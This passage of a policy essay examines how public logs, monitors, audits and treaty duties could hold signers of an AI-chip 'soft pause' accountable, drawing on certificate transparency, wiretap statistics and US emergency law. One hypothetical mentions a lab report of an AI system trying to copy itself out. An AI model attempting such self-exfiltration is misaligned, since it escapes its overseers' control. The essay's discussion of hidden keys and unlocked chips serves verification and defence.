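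Log operators can set off false alarms too. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) announced in January 2026 that an expired certificate log had gone offline. Chrome still listed the log as usable, and Ayer warned that its absence would trigger alarms in monitors that follow every listed log. The operators restored access the same day to prevent what Valsorda called "alert fatigue". A chip log's operator should announce maintenance in the log beforehand, so that monitors can allow for it.

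The same discussion revealed that Ayer's monitor raises no alarm when a log's newest tree head gets old, and Ayer guessed that no other running monitor did either. An old tree head matters little for an expired certificate log, but in a chip log it could hide the revocation of a stolen key.

### Testing the monitors with drills

A weekly log has so little activity that its monitors could fail without anyone noticing. Signers can test the monitors by running drills. One signer logs an irregular entry without warning, waits for the alarms, and then announces that it was a test. Li and colleagues proposed a similar test for the web, in which certificate authorities would regularly issue test certificates to see whether monitors find them.

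A drill must not let anyone run chips that should be idle. In an ordinary week, C could log a second, different authorization for the current week, which is safe because the chips are already running. During a pause, C could log a second authorization for a week that is long past.

C also needs a way to prove afterwards that the drill was planned. Otherwise a signer caught cheating could say that it had only been testing the monitors. Each signer could log a sealed note every Monday, using the kind of commitment that hides a customer's name. Most notes would say "no drill". A drill might then look like this:

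```
Mon, week 14  09:00  A, B and C log their sealed notes
Tue, week 14  14:00  C logs a second authorization for week 14
              14:08  monitor 1 raises an alarm
              14:51  monitor 2 raises an alarm
              16:30  a chip owner telephones C to ask about it
Wed, week 14  14:00  C opens its note: "duplicate, Tuesday 14:00"
```

Monitor 3 never reacted, so its operator has a problem to fix. C can also learn how long its own staff took to answer the phone. In the 1.1.1.1 case, Cloudflare declared an incident more than 31 hours after the first report to the company.

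The signers should open every note at the end of the week, including those marked "no drill". A signer that repeatedly wrote "drill" without holding one would then appear to be preparing an excuse. The rules should also state that an authorization for a paused week never counts as a drill, even if the note is marked "drill".

Passing a few drills is weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. A monitor that misses one irregular entry in five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve monthly drills in a year. Using only duplicates in the drills would also be unwise, because a monitor might catch those and overlook an unknown key.

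### What monitoring costs and who should pay

Logs have become cheap to run. The Tuscolo certificate log costs about $10,000 a year (Ristić 2025, *Waiting for Static CT Logs*), and the part of it that closed in January 2026 had grown to more than 1,100 gigabytes. A chip log that recorded only weekly authorizations would need almost no storage, so five of them should cost well under $50,000 a year in computing.

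Monitoring a weekly log requires little more than a small computer and someone to respond to its alarms. By contrast, Ayer's company keeps a 51-terabyte database of every certificate log. agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) describes how Ayer used the database to find 16 certificate authorities that had issued certificates browsers would reject. Auditors of per-chip licences would need a database about that size or larger.

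A monitor would spend more on staff than on computers. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees. If each employee costs $150,000 a year, two independent monitors with five employees each would cost $1.5 million a year. A levy of $1.50 a year on each of a million chips would cover that.

Relying on volunteers would be cheaper but risky, because a chip log may need monitors for ten years or more. In the discussion of Tuscolo's closure, one volunteer wrote that he would probably stop following some of the 2025 logs because he lacked the resources to keep up, and Ayer mentioned another monitor that was no longer running. Sun and colleagues list Google's free search service as suspended.

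Hicks cites a more general objection, that publishing data can't replace regulation if it leaves the analysis to citizens who lack the time and resources to do it. When English local authorities had to publish datasets in place of formal audits, accountability weakened. The treaty that sets up the signers should therefore fund at least two monitors in rival countries, using different software, and require them to publish every alarm. The levy should go straight to the monitors, since a signer that controlled their budget could cut it after an embarrassing report. Their contracts could require them to read the whole log, and the drills would show whether they were doing so.

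## Judging which kinds of misuse the log can reveal

Even monitors that read every entry can report only what is in the log. They will easily recognize a signature for a paused week as misuse. But a signature that C's director made under threat looks like any other, and a chip with its lock removed needs no signature. The table covers nine cases, assuming that chips require proof of logging and that the witnesses are honest.

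| Misuse | Does the log show it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A thief signs with C's key | With other evidence | C's own list of its signatures |
| The signers secretly exempt one state | Yes for weekly authorizations; per-chip licences need an audit | Auditors' copies of each batch |
| C uses its veto as blackmail | With other evidence | A letter or witness that reveals the demand |
| Somebody forces C to sign | No | Testimony from C's staff |
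| All three signers act on a pretext | With other evidence | The documents behind their stated reasons |
| A signer refuses one country's licences more often | With other evidence, and the motive stays open | Auditors' records, matched test requests |
| The signers widen their mandate step by step | Yes | The founding treaty, for comparison |
| A manufacturer hides a second key in the chip | No | Imaging, review of the design |
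| An owner runs chips with the lock removed | No | Power use, inspections |

A state that wants a secret exemption can no longer get one by stockpiling signatures, so it would probably use hidden keys or chips without locks.

### A true record of a false statement

Hicks points out that a log's security properties cannot ensure that its entries are true. The proofs and timestamps show that an entry was in the log by a certain time and that nobody has altered it since. They don't show whether the entry was true when C signed it, or whether C gave its real reasons. Hicks gives the example of a business that logs its salaries to reveal any pay gap. The log would preserve invented figures just as well as real ones, and employees could expose the invented ones only if they could check their own entries.

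The name on a log entry can also be misleading about who controls the key. People sometimes transfer bitcoin by handing over the keys offline, which leaves no record on the blockchain. Similarly, C's director could give C's signing device and smartcards to A's government. Later entries would still carry C's name, but two bodies would control a pause that was meant to require three.

### Theft, threats and pretexts

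A signature that is in the log but not on C's own list may point to a thief, but C could also have signed something improper and left it off the list. If C's device counts its signatures, a count that matches the log means somebody used the device itself, and door records and film may show who. A count that matches C's shorter list means somebody had a copy of the key. If all three signatures appear for a paused week and all three bodies claim theft, collusion is more likely than theft.

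A signature made under threat is mathematically the same as a willing one. C could agree on a duress signal with A and B, such as a small change in the wording of its entry, but the chips would run anyway. The signal also stops working once the people making the threats learn of it. Dividing control of C's key among people in several countries is probably better, because a threat would then have to reach more than one of them.

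Blackmail leaves more evidence. Suppose C refuses to sign for week three because A's country has not let safety inspectors into its laboratories. C's host government privately offers the signature in exchange for lower steel tariffs. A's government cuts the tariffs on Saturday, and C signs on Sunday. The log shows the refusal, the stated reason, and the dates of the refusal and the signature, which a journalist can compare with the news about tariffs.

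But honest bargaining can leave the same pattern. If A's government had admitted the inspectors on Saturday, C would have been right to sign on Sunday. The treaty could therefore require C to state, with every refusal, what would change its mind. A leaked letter about tariffs would then contradict a condition that C had signed. The log can't show that C's reason was false, but it prevents C from changing its story when other evidence turns up.

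Collusion by all three signers may leave the fullest record of any kind of misuse. Suppose they halt the world's chips for a year, citing a laboratory's report that an AI system tried to copy itself out. Their real aim is to help their host governments, which own many older chips without locks. The log would contain 156 refusals, each with a lawful reason. If the signers had to log a hash of the report with the first refusal, outside experts could examine the original once the confidentiality period ended. They might find that the incident never happened, but if it did, they still couldn't tell whether the signers would have halted the chips without something to gain.

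### A mandate that grows

Signers who widen their mandate may do so openly and believe that each step is justified. The legal basis for their refusals might change like this:

```
year 1   Article 9(2)             AI that is about to cause mass casualties
year 3   Article 9(2), note 4     AI that could help somebody cause them
year 5   Article 9(2), note 11    training runs the signers have not reviewed
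year 8   Article 9(2), note 19    failure to pay the signers' review fees
```

Monitors should regularly publish a comparison of current practice with the original treaty, because gradual changes are hard to see when each entry is compared only with the one before. Comparing year 8 with year 1, for example, can show that a power meant for emergencies is now used to collect debts. Whether such a change is an abuse or a sensible adaptation is a political judgement.

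*Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'* (Granick et al., 2019) treats American wiretapping as a cautionary tale of this kind. A wiretap lets police listen to someone's calls or read their messages as they happen, and a judge has to approve it. Published records at least show what police use wiretaps for. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists narcotics as the most serious offence in 51% of applications, and homicide or assault in about 6%.

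### Refusal rates of 2% and 6%

Signers can single out one country only if they issue per-chip licences. Suppose auditors find that a signer refused 20 of 1,000 requests from country X and 60 of 1,000 from country Y. Some gap could arise by chance even if the signer treated both countries alike. The standard error measures how large such chance gaps typically are:

```
overall rate     80 refusals in 2,000 requests = 0.04
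standard error   √(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.00876
gap              (0.06 − 0.02) / 0.00876 = 4.6 standard errors
```

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200,000 comparisons. Auditors comparing 50 countries would check 1,225 pairs, and about 56 of those would differ by more than two standard errors even if the signer were fair. A gap of 4.6 standard errors would still stand out. But if each country had made only 100 requests, the same rates would differ by just 1.4 standard errors, so a signer could mistreat a small customer for a long time before auditors could detect it.

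The calculation also assumes that the signer decided each request separately. A single chip in Petrie's design could send 1,000 requests, one for each circuit. If the signer decided requests in groups of 20, the figures would represent one refusal in 50 decisions for X and three in 50 for Y, a gap of only about one standard error. Auditors should count decisions instead of requests.

Even a real disparity can have an innocent cause. Suppose the signer is stricter with requests for chips that are missing from the official registry:

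| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Registered chips | 9 of 900 refused (1%) | 5 of 500 refused (1%) |
| Unregistered chips | 11 of 100 refused (11%) | 55 of 500 refused (11%) |
| All requests | 20 of 1,000 refused (2%) | 60 of 1,000 refused (6%) |

The signer has applied the same rule to both countries, but Y has more unregistered chips. The signer may also have adopted the rule because it knew that Y's registry was in poor shape. The numbers would be the same in either case. Auditors could learn more by sending matched requests from their own machines in both countries, which would reveal unequal treatment but not the motive.

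Equal totals don't prove fairness either. When the pandemic cancelled school exams in the UK in 2020, an algorithm set grades so that each school's results resembled its earlier ones. As Hicks explains, the overall results looked normal by design, but students could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions to see how the algorithm had affected them. Likewise, a signer could refuse 4% of requests from every country but aim most of one country's refusals at a single company. To detect this, the company would need its own record of what it had requested and received.

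### What phone companies' records revealed

An independent record can also expose entries missing from the log. For example, two groups count American wiretaps. Judges and prosecutors must report them to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes an annual total. Phone companies, which carry out the wiretaps, have begun to publish their own figures.

Albert Gidari, a lawyer who worked on privacy at Stanford, compared the two. Gidari (2016), in *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up*, found that four companies had reported about three times as many wiretaps as the courts had for the whole country:

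| Year | Official total | Phone companies' total |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3,554 | 10,712 |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 11,633 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | At least 3,904 |

The last row combines newer reports. T-Mobile's *Transparency Report for 2025* (2026), which includes Sprint (one of Gidari's four companies), lists 2,755 wiretap orders, which by itself is more than the official total. Verizon's *US Transparency Report 2H 2025* gives 605 for the year, and AT&T's *Transparency Report* gives 544 for July to December.

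In Just Security's *The Government’s Wiretap Orders Still Don’t Add Up*, Gidari tested several innocent explanations for the 2014 gap. Companies might count a 30-day extension as a new order, but adding all 1,532 extensions to the 3,514 wiretaps that police installed gives only 5,046. Companies might also count each phone separately when one order covers several, but the official report listed only 3,552 devices and places. Several companies could have received the same order, but 96% of the wiretaps were on mobile devices, each of which normally has one carrier.

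Including extensions raises the official total for 2025 to 2,977, which still leaves a gap with T-Mobile's count. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. T-Mobile counts orders it received during the year, while U.S. Courts count wiretaps that ended during the year and leave out reports that fail their quality checks.

Missing paperwork probably explains some of the rest. The Markup's *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight* (2021) describes a study by the courts' research centre. Participants did not know whether adding a phone number to an investigation required a new wiretap or just an extension, and some states refused to report. Stephen Smith, the judge who complained about forgotten sealed orders, noticed that Dallas had reported no wiretaps.

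The case of the Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures shows why the second count is useful. The courts could not have counted the forged orders, because no judge had issued them. Gidari presumes that the phone company did count them, since it had carried them out.

Gidari could show that wiretaps were missing from the official count, but not which ones. If both sides had recorded the same reference number for each order, anyone with access to the two lists could have identified the missing ones. Similarly, data centres could keep the hash of every authorization their machines accept, and inspectors could look for hashes that aren't in the log. Everyone should also agree beforehand on what counts as one authorization, so that no one can blame a gap on different definitions.

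### Power meters, inspections and whistleblowers

A cheating data centre owner would leave the improper authorization off the centre's list, so inspectors also need records that the owner can't easily edit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check what AI chips are doing: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. According to the paper, states could probably get around the technical methods until much more research has been done.

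Power use is one of the best clues to chips that run without a lock. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts at full load. If inspectors can predict a site's normal consumption to within 5%, they could still miss 5,000 working chips. Cheating is easier to detect during a pause. If idle chips draw 70 watts each, the site should use only 7 megawatts, and the same 5% error would hide about 550 working chips. The owner might say that the extra power went to ordinary computing, and someone would then have to inspect the site.

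Random inspection could verify the soft pause, according to *d/acc*. In one simple test, inspectors could restart some machines and withhold new licences. Petrie's blocks start with no usage allowance when the power comes on, so any chip that still worked would have no effective lock. If 5% of a site's chips were unlocked, testing 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The test doesn't help with undeclared data centres. Finding those takes intelligence work, perhaps with help from satellite images.

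The restart test would also miss a hidden key, because the chip would behave properly until somebody supplied a licence signed with that key. Finding the key means examining the circuits. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) studied how to detect malicious changes in manufactured chips. Electronics For You reports that the researchers found every change in chips with 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre technology, with 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small units that carry out a chip's logic. At 28 nanometres, a tiny impurity could block the comparison for a whole row of cells, and AI chips use much finer technology than that.

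Petrie's design makes the search easier because each block checks its own licences, so a hidden key would have to be in most of the thousands of blocks to be of any use. Inspectors could study ten blocks closely instead of the whole chip. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same and each of a block's 9,000 gates counted as one cell, they would have about 30 false alarms to investigate.

Comparing a chip with its design won't reveal a second key if the manufacturer put that key in the design. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original design is clean, so outsiders would have to review it too. A clean design doesn't rule out later changes at the factory. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 designers in total tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three experts who inserted malicious circuits. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable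 weaknesses.

Some imaging methods destroy the chip. X-ray methods might leave it intact, but research on them is at an early stage. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) suggests combining destructive methods with cut-and-choose, in which inspectors take apart a random sample and the owner uses the rest. If 1% of a large batch had the hidden key, inspectors would have to destroy 299 chips for a 95% chance of including one that had it. At $30,000 each, that would cost about $9 million. Sampling from the data centre under suspicion makes more sense, because inspectors need to destroy only one chip if all the chips there have the key.

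Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a plot that involves many people. If 200 technicians know that a site's chips have no locks, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If only ten designers know about a hidden key, the chance is about 10%. But a designer who came forward might have unusually strong proof. If every chip in a production run had the key, the designer could publish a weekly authorization signed with it, and anyone with one of those chips could test whether the authorization let it run during a pause.

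## Making sure someone acts on what the log shows

Suppose the designer publishes that authorization and chip owners in several countries confirm that it works. Everyone now knows about the hidden key, but the favoured government's chips are still running. On the web, when a certificate authority is exposed, browser makers can stop trusting it, which makes its certificates nearly worthless. A log for AI chips needs somebody with comparable power, or rules that take effect even if nobody acts.

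### How browser makers remove a certificate authority

Symantec once ran one of the largest certificate businesses. In January 2017, a post to a public newsgroup drew attention to a series of questionable Symantec certificates. According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight. Symantec had also known for some time about security weaknesses at those organizations. Coming after an earlier incident in 2015, these failures led Chrome's developers to lose confidence in the company.

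Rejecting every Symantec certificate at once would have broken many websites, so Chrome rejected them in stages. It first stopped trusting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. In spring 2018 it rejected those issued before June 2016, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* calls the most at-risk. Google had required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, so outsiders knew least about the older ones. Chrome planned to reject nearly all the rest in October 2018, 21 months after the newsgroup post. By then Symantec had chosen to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of rebuilding it.

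Chrome acted faster against two smaller authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. On 30 May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates from either authority that were logged after 31 July. Older certificates kept working until they expired. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress after public incident reports.

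Chrome enforces that cut-off using the timestamps on the logs' receipts, so the log helps to carry out the penalty as well as justify it. A certificate authority writes the issue date on its certificates and could backdate them, but it can't backdate a receipt without a log operator's help.

Google's policy is to keep an authority only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk, and Google decides whether it does. Google therefore didn't have to prove in court that either company had harmed anyone.

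### Nobody can drop a signer

Hicks observes that only browser makers can act when a certificate log exposes a bad authority. No party would have similar power over the signers of the soft pause. A, B and C would be international bodies that get their authority from states, and those states might disagree about whether C had done anything wrong.

Removing a signer would also have a very different effect from removing a certificate authority. A website that loses its certificate authority can buy a certificate from another one the same day. If the chips stopped accepting C's signatures, no other body could supply the missing signature, and every chip would stop. That would not punish C for withholding its signature as blackmail, because C was threatening to stop the chips anyway. If C had helped to restart chips secretly during a pause, dropping it would at least halt them again, but nobody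 could then end the pause lawfully. The chips' rules also require C's consent to replace its key.

A and B could refuse to sign until C explained itself, but that too would stop the chips. Chipmakers could leave C's key out of their next design, but that would take years to have any effect. States can more usefully cut C's budget or dismiss its directors. Sanctions should therefore target the people who control C's key and leave the key in use.

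### What happened when a law limited the browsers

Legislation can weaken even a powerful enforcer. In 2024 the European Union amended eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification. Article 45 now requires browsers to recognize "qualified" website certificates and show users the identity of the person or organization behind the site. Browser makers choose which ordinary certificate authorities to trust, but national supervisors decide which companies may issue qualified certificates.

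EFF, an American digital rights group, objected to a draft that would have required browsers to trust these companies, and not remove them, even if they failed the browsers' own security requirements. Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues (2025) describe in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* how the dispute escalated in 2023, when a draft leaked and more than 500 scientists signed an open letter against it. Supporters of the law called some of the criticism disinformation. Many of the best-known arguments concern drafts that differ from the law the EU adopted.

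The adopted text added Article 45a, which lets a browser maker take "precautionary measures" against particular certificates. The procedure is as follows:

1. The browser maker must have substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity.
2. It writes to the European Commission, the national supervisor, the company that issued the certificate and the certificate's holder.
3. The supervisor investigates.
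4. If the supervisor leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it must ask the browser maker to end the measures.

Article 45a lets browsers distrust a qualified certificate for a time when they detect a security problem, so R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score* goes too far when it says they can't. In a statement annexed to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), the Commission reads the law much more mildly, saying that the duty covers only the display of identity and doesn't restrict browsers' own security policies.

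The technical standard may ease part of the dispute. It lets a website use an ordinary certificate for the encrypted connection and a separate qualified one for its identity, so a browser could reject a company's certificates for encryption and still display the website's identity. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) adopts this standard but applies only from 6 January 2027. Dikshit and colleagues found that many of the claimed risks and benefits still depend on how the parties implement the law.

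Chrome's case against Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock was based on a year of poor conduct, which might not count as a breach affecting an identified set of certificates. On a strict reading of Article 45a, a company could therefore keep its status despite repeated failures. A treaty on AI chips should let states act against a signer for a pattern of ignored alarms, without having to prove a specific breach. C's host country shouldn't investigate C, and any precaution should stay in force until the investigators have finished.

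### Fifty years of emergency reviews

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 is a good test of whether records and scheduled reviews restrain people with emergency powers. It lets a president declare an emergency and gain powers set out in many other laws. Congress wrote it after a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, including one declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism". One congressman said lawmakers were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with the problem.

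Under the Act, each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency within six months of its declaration and every six months after that. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) reports that Congress doesn't routinely do so. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency of 1979 in two consecutive six-month periods and concluded both times that it should continue. The researchers found no public record of Congress or its committees meeting to discuss ending any emergency between those reviews and 2005–06. The Iran emergency was still in force in November 2025, 92 six-month periods after it was declared.

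By February 2025, members of Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to end an emergency, and only one, which concerned COVID-19, had become law. A president can veto such a resolution, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. The Act sets deadlines for committees and votes but has no explicit way to enforce them.

The government has complied somewhat better with its duty to keep records. Under *50 USC 1641* (OpenJurist), the president must keep a file and index of significant emergency orders, send the orders to Congress promptly, and report the government's spending under each emergency every six months. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act Expenditure Reports* (2023) found evidence that the government had submitted spending reports for emergencies involving economic sanctions powers. It found none for other emergencies, but some reports may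 have gone straight to committees, and no single archive holds them all.

Some members of Congress had to ask for the COVID-19 spending reports. In July 2023, about two and a half years after the first report was due, President Biden assigned the health secretary to submit them. A public log with a slot for each report would have shown that one was missing on the day it was due. But it was never a secret that the six-month reviews weren't happening, and nobody had to hold them.

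#### Stopping the calendar

In 2025, House leaders found a way to avoid even the votes that members could force. President Trump had used emergency powers to impose tariffs. Under the Act, a committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution to end an emergency, and the House votes within three more. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explains that the House can keep the 15 days from passing by declaring that days are not calendar days.

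The House passed three such rules between March and September 2025, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026), and the last ran until 31 January 2026. Meanwhile, the Senate passed a resolution against the tariffs on Canada, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that it stalled because the House had suspended its own procedure. In February, several Republicans objected to extending the freeze to the end of July. The House then voted 219 to 211 to end the Canada emergency, which PBS's *House rebukes Trump's tariffs on Canada, passes SAVE Act* (2026) called a "largely symbolic" rebuke.

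The Supreme Court settled the matter nine days later by ruling that the emergency law behind the tariffs doesn't authorize tariffs. The importers and several states that brought the cases had a financial reason to sue, and the court was obliged to answer them. Members of Congress mostly had reasons to avoid a vote.

### A council that acts in public

Some blockchain networks handle emergency powers differently. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has a security council of twelve people. Any nine of them can change the network's core software immediately, for example to stop a theft. The change is a public transaction, so anyone can see it within minutes. Arbitrum's constitution also requires the council to publish a report afterwards explaining what it did and why.

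The signers of the soft pause would work under similar conditions, since their authorizations and refusals would be public immediately and their reasons would follow within six months. They should avoid a weakness in Arbitrum's rule, which requires a report at an appropriate time after the emergency but sets no deadline. A council that wanted to say nothing could argue for a long time that it was still too early to report.

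Arbitrum's token holders can also respond, because they elect the council and can vote members out early. They have reason to care, since a misused emergency power would probably lower the value of their tokens. The council is a poor model for an AI treaty in one respect, because token holders mostly want the network to keep running, while the states behind a pause may have opposing goals.

### Does publishing a record make anyone accountable?

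According to Hicks, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni found little evidence that disclosure holds anyone to account effectively. Ferry and Eckersley's study of English local authorities that published datasets in place of formal audits supports the same conclusion.

Ferry and Eckersley also noted, as an exception, that publishing data can help people work around corrupt official auditors or a lack of effective regulation. This exception could easily apply to AI chips, because the official auditors of an international signer might depend on the same governments that control the signer.

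Defenders of logs answer that courts and auditors need evidence, and that the people who run a system usually hold most of it. Hicks mentions Horizon, the accounting software behind one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch operators over shortfalls that the software had reported. People often assume that a program ran correctly unless somebody shows otherwise, and the accused had no good way to show that Horizon was wrong.

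Secrecy can also keep a court from considering the merits of a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and others who sued couldn't show that the government would intercept their own communications. A public log might have given them the evidence they needed.

Under Article 45k of the amended eIDAS regulation, a court in the EU can't reject an electronic ledger as evidence just because it is electronic. If the ledger meets certain requirements and an approved provider runs it, the court must presume that its records are intact and in the right order unless someone proves otherwise, but it doesn't have to presume that they are true.

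The evidence favours Etzioni's view that publication alone is not enough. Anyone could see that Congress was skipping its reviews, and the gap between the two counts of American wiretaps was still there a decade after Gidari pointed it out. Certificate Transparency is the defenders' best example, and it depends on browser makers who already had the power to punish certificate authorities. But the defenders are right that an auditor without a log has to rely on the signer's own files, and DigiNotar's files were on machines that an intruder controlled. A log of weekly authorizations is so cheap that a treaty can include both a log and an auditor, but the auditor will cost more and states will be more tempted to leave it out.

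### When publicity does harm

Publicity could warn the people a pause is meant to stop. Suppose the signers learn that a company is about to finish training a dangerous model. They log their refusals at noon on Thursday, and the chips stop at midnight on Sunday. The company then has 84 hours to copy the unfinished model to older chips without locks.

The signers could shorten this warning with sealed entries. On Thursday each signer would log a commitment to either an authorization or a refusal, and at six on Sunday evening they would all reveal their choices. The company would have six hours' warning instead of 84. A missing commitment on Thursday would still reveal an outage in time for repairs. But this wouldn't work with chips that require two days' public notice of an authorization, so designers would have to choose between protecting against a secret restart and starting a pause with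 little warning.

Per-chip licences are less of a problem. A customer learns of a refusal when its licence doesn't arrive, and the log can hide the customer's name from everyone else.

Publicity might also discourage signers from ordering a justified pause. If a million chips cost $30,000 each and last four years, a week's halt wastes about $140 million of hardware. Everyone would know which body had caused the halt, but if the pause worked, no one would see the disaster it prevented, so signing every week would be much safer for C's directors.

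Scrutiny can also distort decisions in other ways. Hicks cites research in which people who knew they were being watched began to hide what they did, and warns that officials may keep fewer records to avoid blame. C's council might stop taking minutes and give the same bland reason for every decision. These are good reasons to seal the council's deliberations for a few months, but weak reasons to hide the refusal itself, because owners would notice on Monday anyway that their chips had stopped.

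### Five duties worth writing into the treaty

#### A deadline to answer alarms

Under the industry's rules, a certificate authority that receives a report of a bad certificate has 24 hours to investigate and send a preliminary reply. In serious cases, such as a stolen key, it must also revoke the certificate within 24 hours. Signers could work to the same deadline. When a monitor posts an alarm, the log would open a slot for the signer's answer, so everyone could see whether the signer had answered.

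The duty to answer should apply only to alarms from the officially funded monitors, or a hostile state could overwhelm C with complaints. It works best against theft and carelessness, the problems behind Cloudflare's late response to its unauthorized certificates. It won't help if all three signers are colluding, because they will give prompt but false answers.

#### An outside auditor

So someone must be able to check the answers. The UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office audits how the authorities obtain people's communications data. Hicks notes that it can require public bodies and phone companies to give whatever help an audit needs. An auditor of chip signers would need similar powers to open sealed reasons, read council minutes, interview staff and inspect signing devices.

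This is probably the most valuable of the five duties, because it addresses Etzioni's complaint that citizens lack the time to analyse what governments publish. The auditor should have a fixed budget and come from countries that host none of the signers. Its findings should go into the log on a fixed date, with secret passages sealed. Fines would be a poor remedy, because companies treat them as a cost of business, as Hicks points out, and a treaty body would pay them with its member states' money.

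#### A right to sue

Chip owners have an obvious interest in challenging a refusal. People harmed by a secret exemption are harder to identify. A company that kept its machines idle while a rival's kept running has lost something, but a court might call the loss speculative, as in *Clapper*. International bodies are also often immune from lawsuits in national courts. The treaty would have to waive that immunity, name one court and specify who can bring a case.

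The court could order C to answer an alarm or open a sealed document early, but it shouldn't be able to order C to sign, because that would let one judge end a pause. Owners also shouldn't be able to claim damages if C refuses in good faith. Otherwise C could owe $140 million a week for wrongly stopping the chips but nothing for wrongly letting them run. Courts are also slow. The tariff cases took about ten months, and a pause might last only a year.

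#### Suspending a signer's leaders

If C's leaders ignore alarms or the auditor finds that they lied, member states could suspend them and give control of C's key to a caretaker council. The treaty should name the caretakers in advance, all from countries that host none of the signers. This works only if people outside C hold enough smartcards to use a copy of the key without C's help.

The danger is that the caretakers could take away C's veto during a legitimate pause. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring both a published finding from the auditor and the votes of two-thirds of the member states. Even so, I expect governments to fight harder over this clause than over anything else in the scheme, because a state that trusts C to protect it has little reason to trust the caretakers.

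#### A mandate that lapses

A proposal from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, would end American emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approves them, so inaction would end an emergency instead of extending it. The *Fact Sheet* from POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, would apply renewal rules to the more than 40 emergencies already in force and require a status report every six months.

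The idea needs changing for AI chips. When an emergency lapses, normal law returns by itself, but chips that have stopped stay stopped until somebody signs. A lapse can't restart them. It can only remove the people who have failed to explain themselves, so it should work as an automatic version of suspension. With C's slot for week three empty and no word from C, the timetable might be:

```
Thu, week 2   12:00  C's slot is empty; monitors raise the alarm
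Fri, week 2   12:00  C's answer is due
Mon, week 3   00:00  the chips stop
Thu, week 3   12:00  the auditor's first findings are due
Thu, week 4   12:00  C's leaders lose their mandate unless they have
                     explained the entry or the states vote to keep them
```

The chips would still be off when the caretakers took over, and the caretakers would have to decide for themselves whether to sign. An attacker who wanted to restart the chips would therefore gain little by cutting C's connection to make it miss the deadline. The same timetable could apply to an unexplained authorization during a pause, except that the caretakers should refuse to sign until they know what happened.

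Under this timetable, the world's AI chips would be idle for ten and a half days before C's leaders lost their mandate, which is a long time when the cause is one body's refusal to explain itself. A shorter deadline would save money, but C's leaders could then lose their mandate because a bad flood or a well-planned cyberattack kept them from responding in time. States could set a shorter deadline for repeated failures to explain entries, such as one week for the third within a year.

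The dates should be in the log before the scheme starts, and the witnesses' timestamps should decide when each deadline has passed. Any change to the dates should take effect only after 90 days, like a change to the quorum. A majority could still vote to stop counting days, as the House did, but the vote would take effect too late to protect the leaders it was meant to help.
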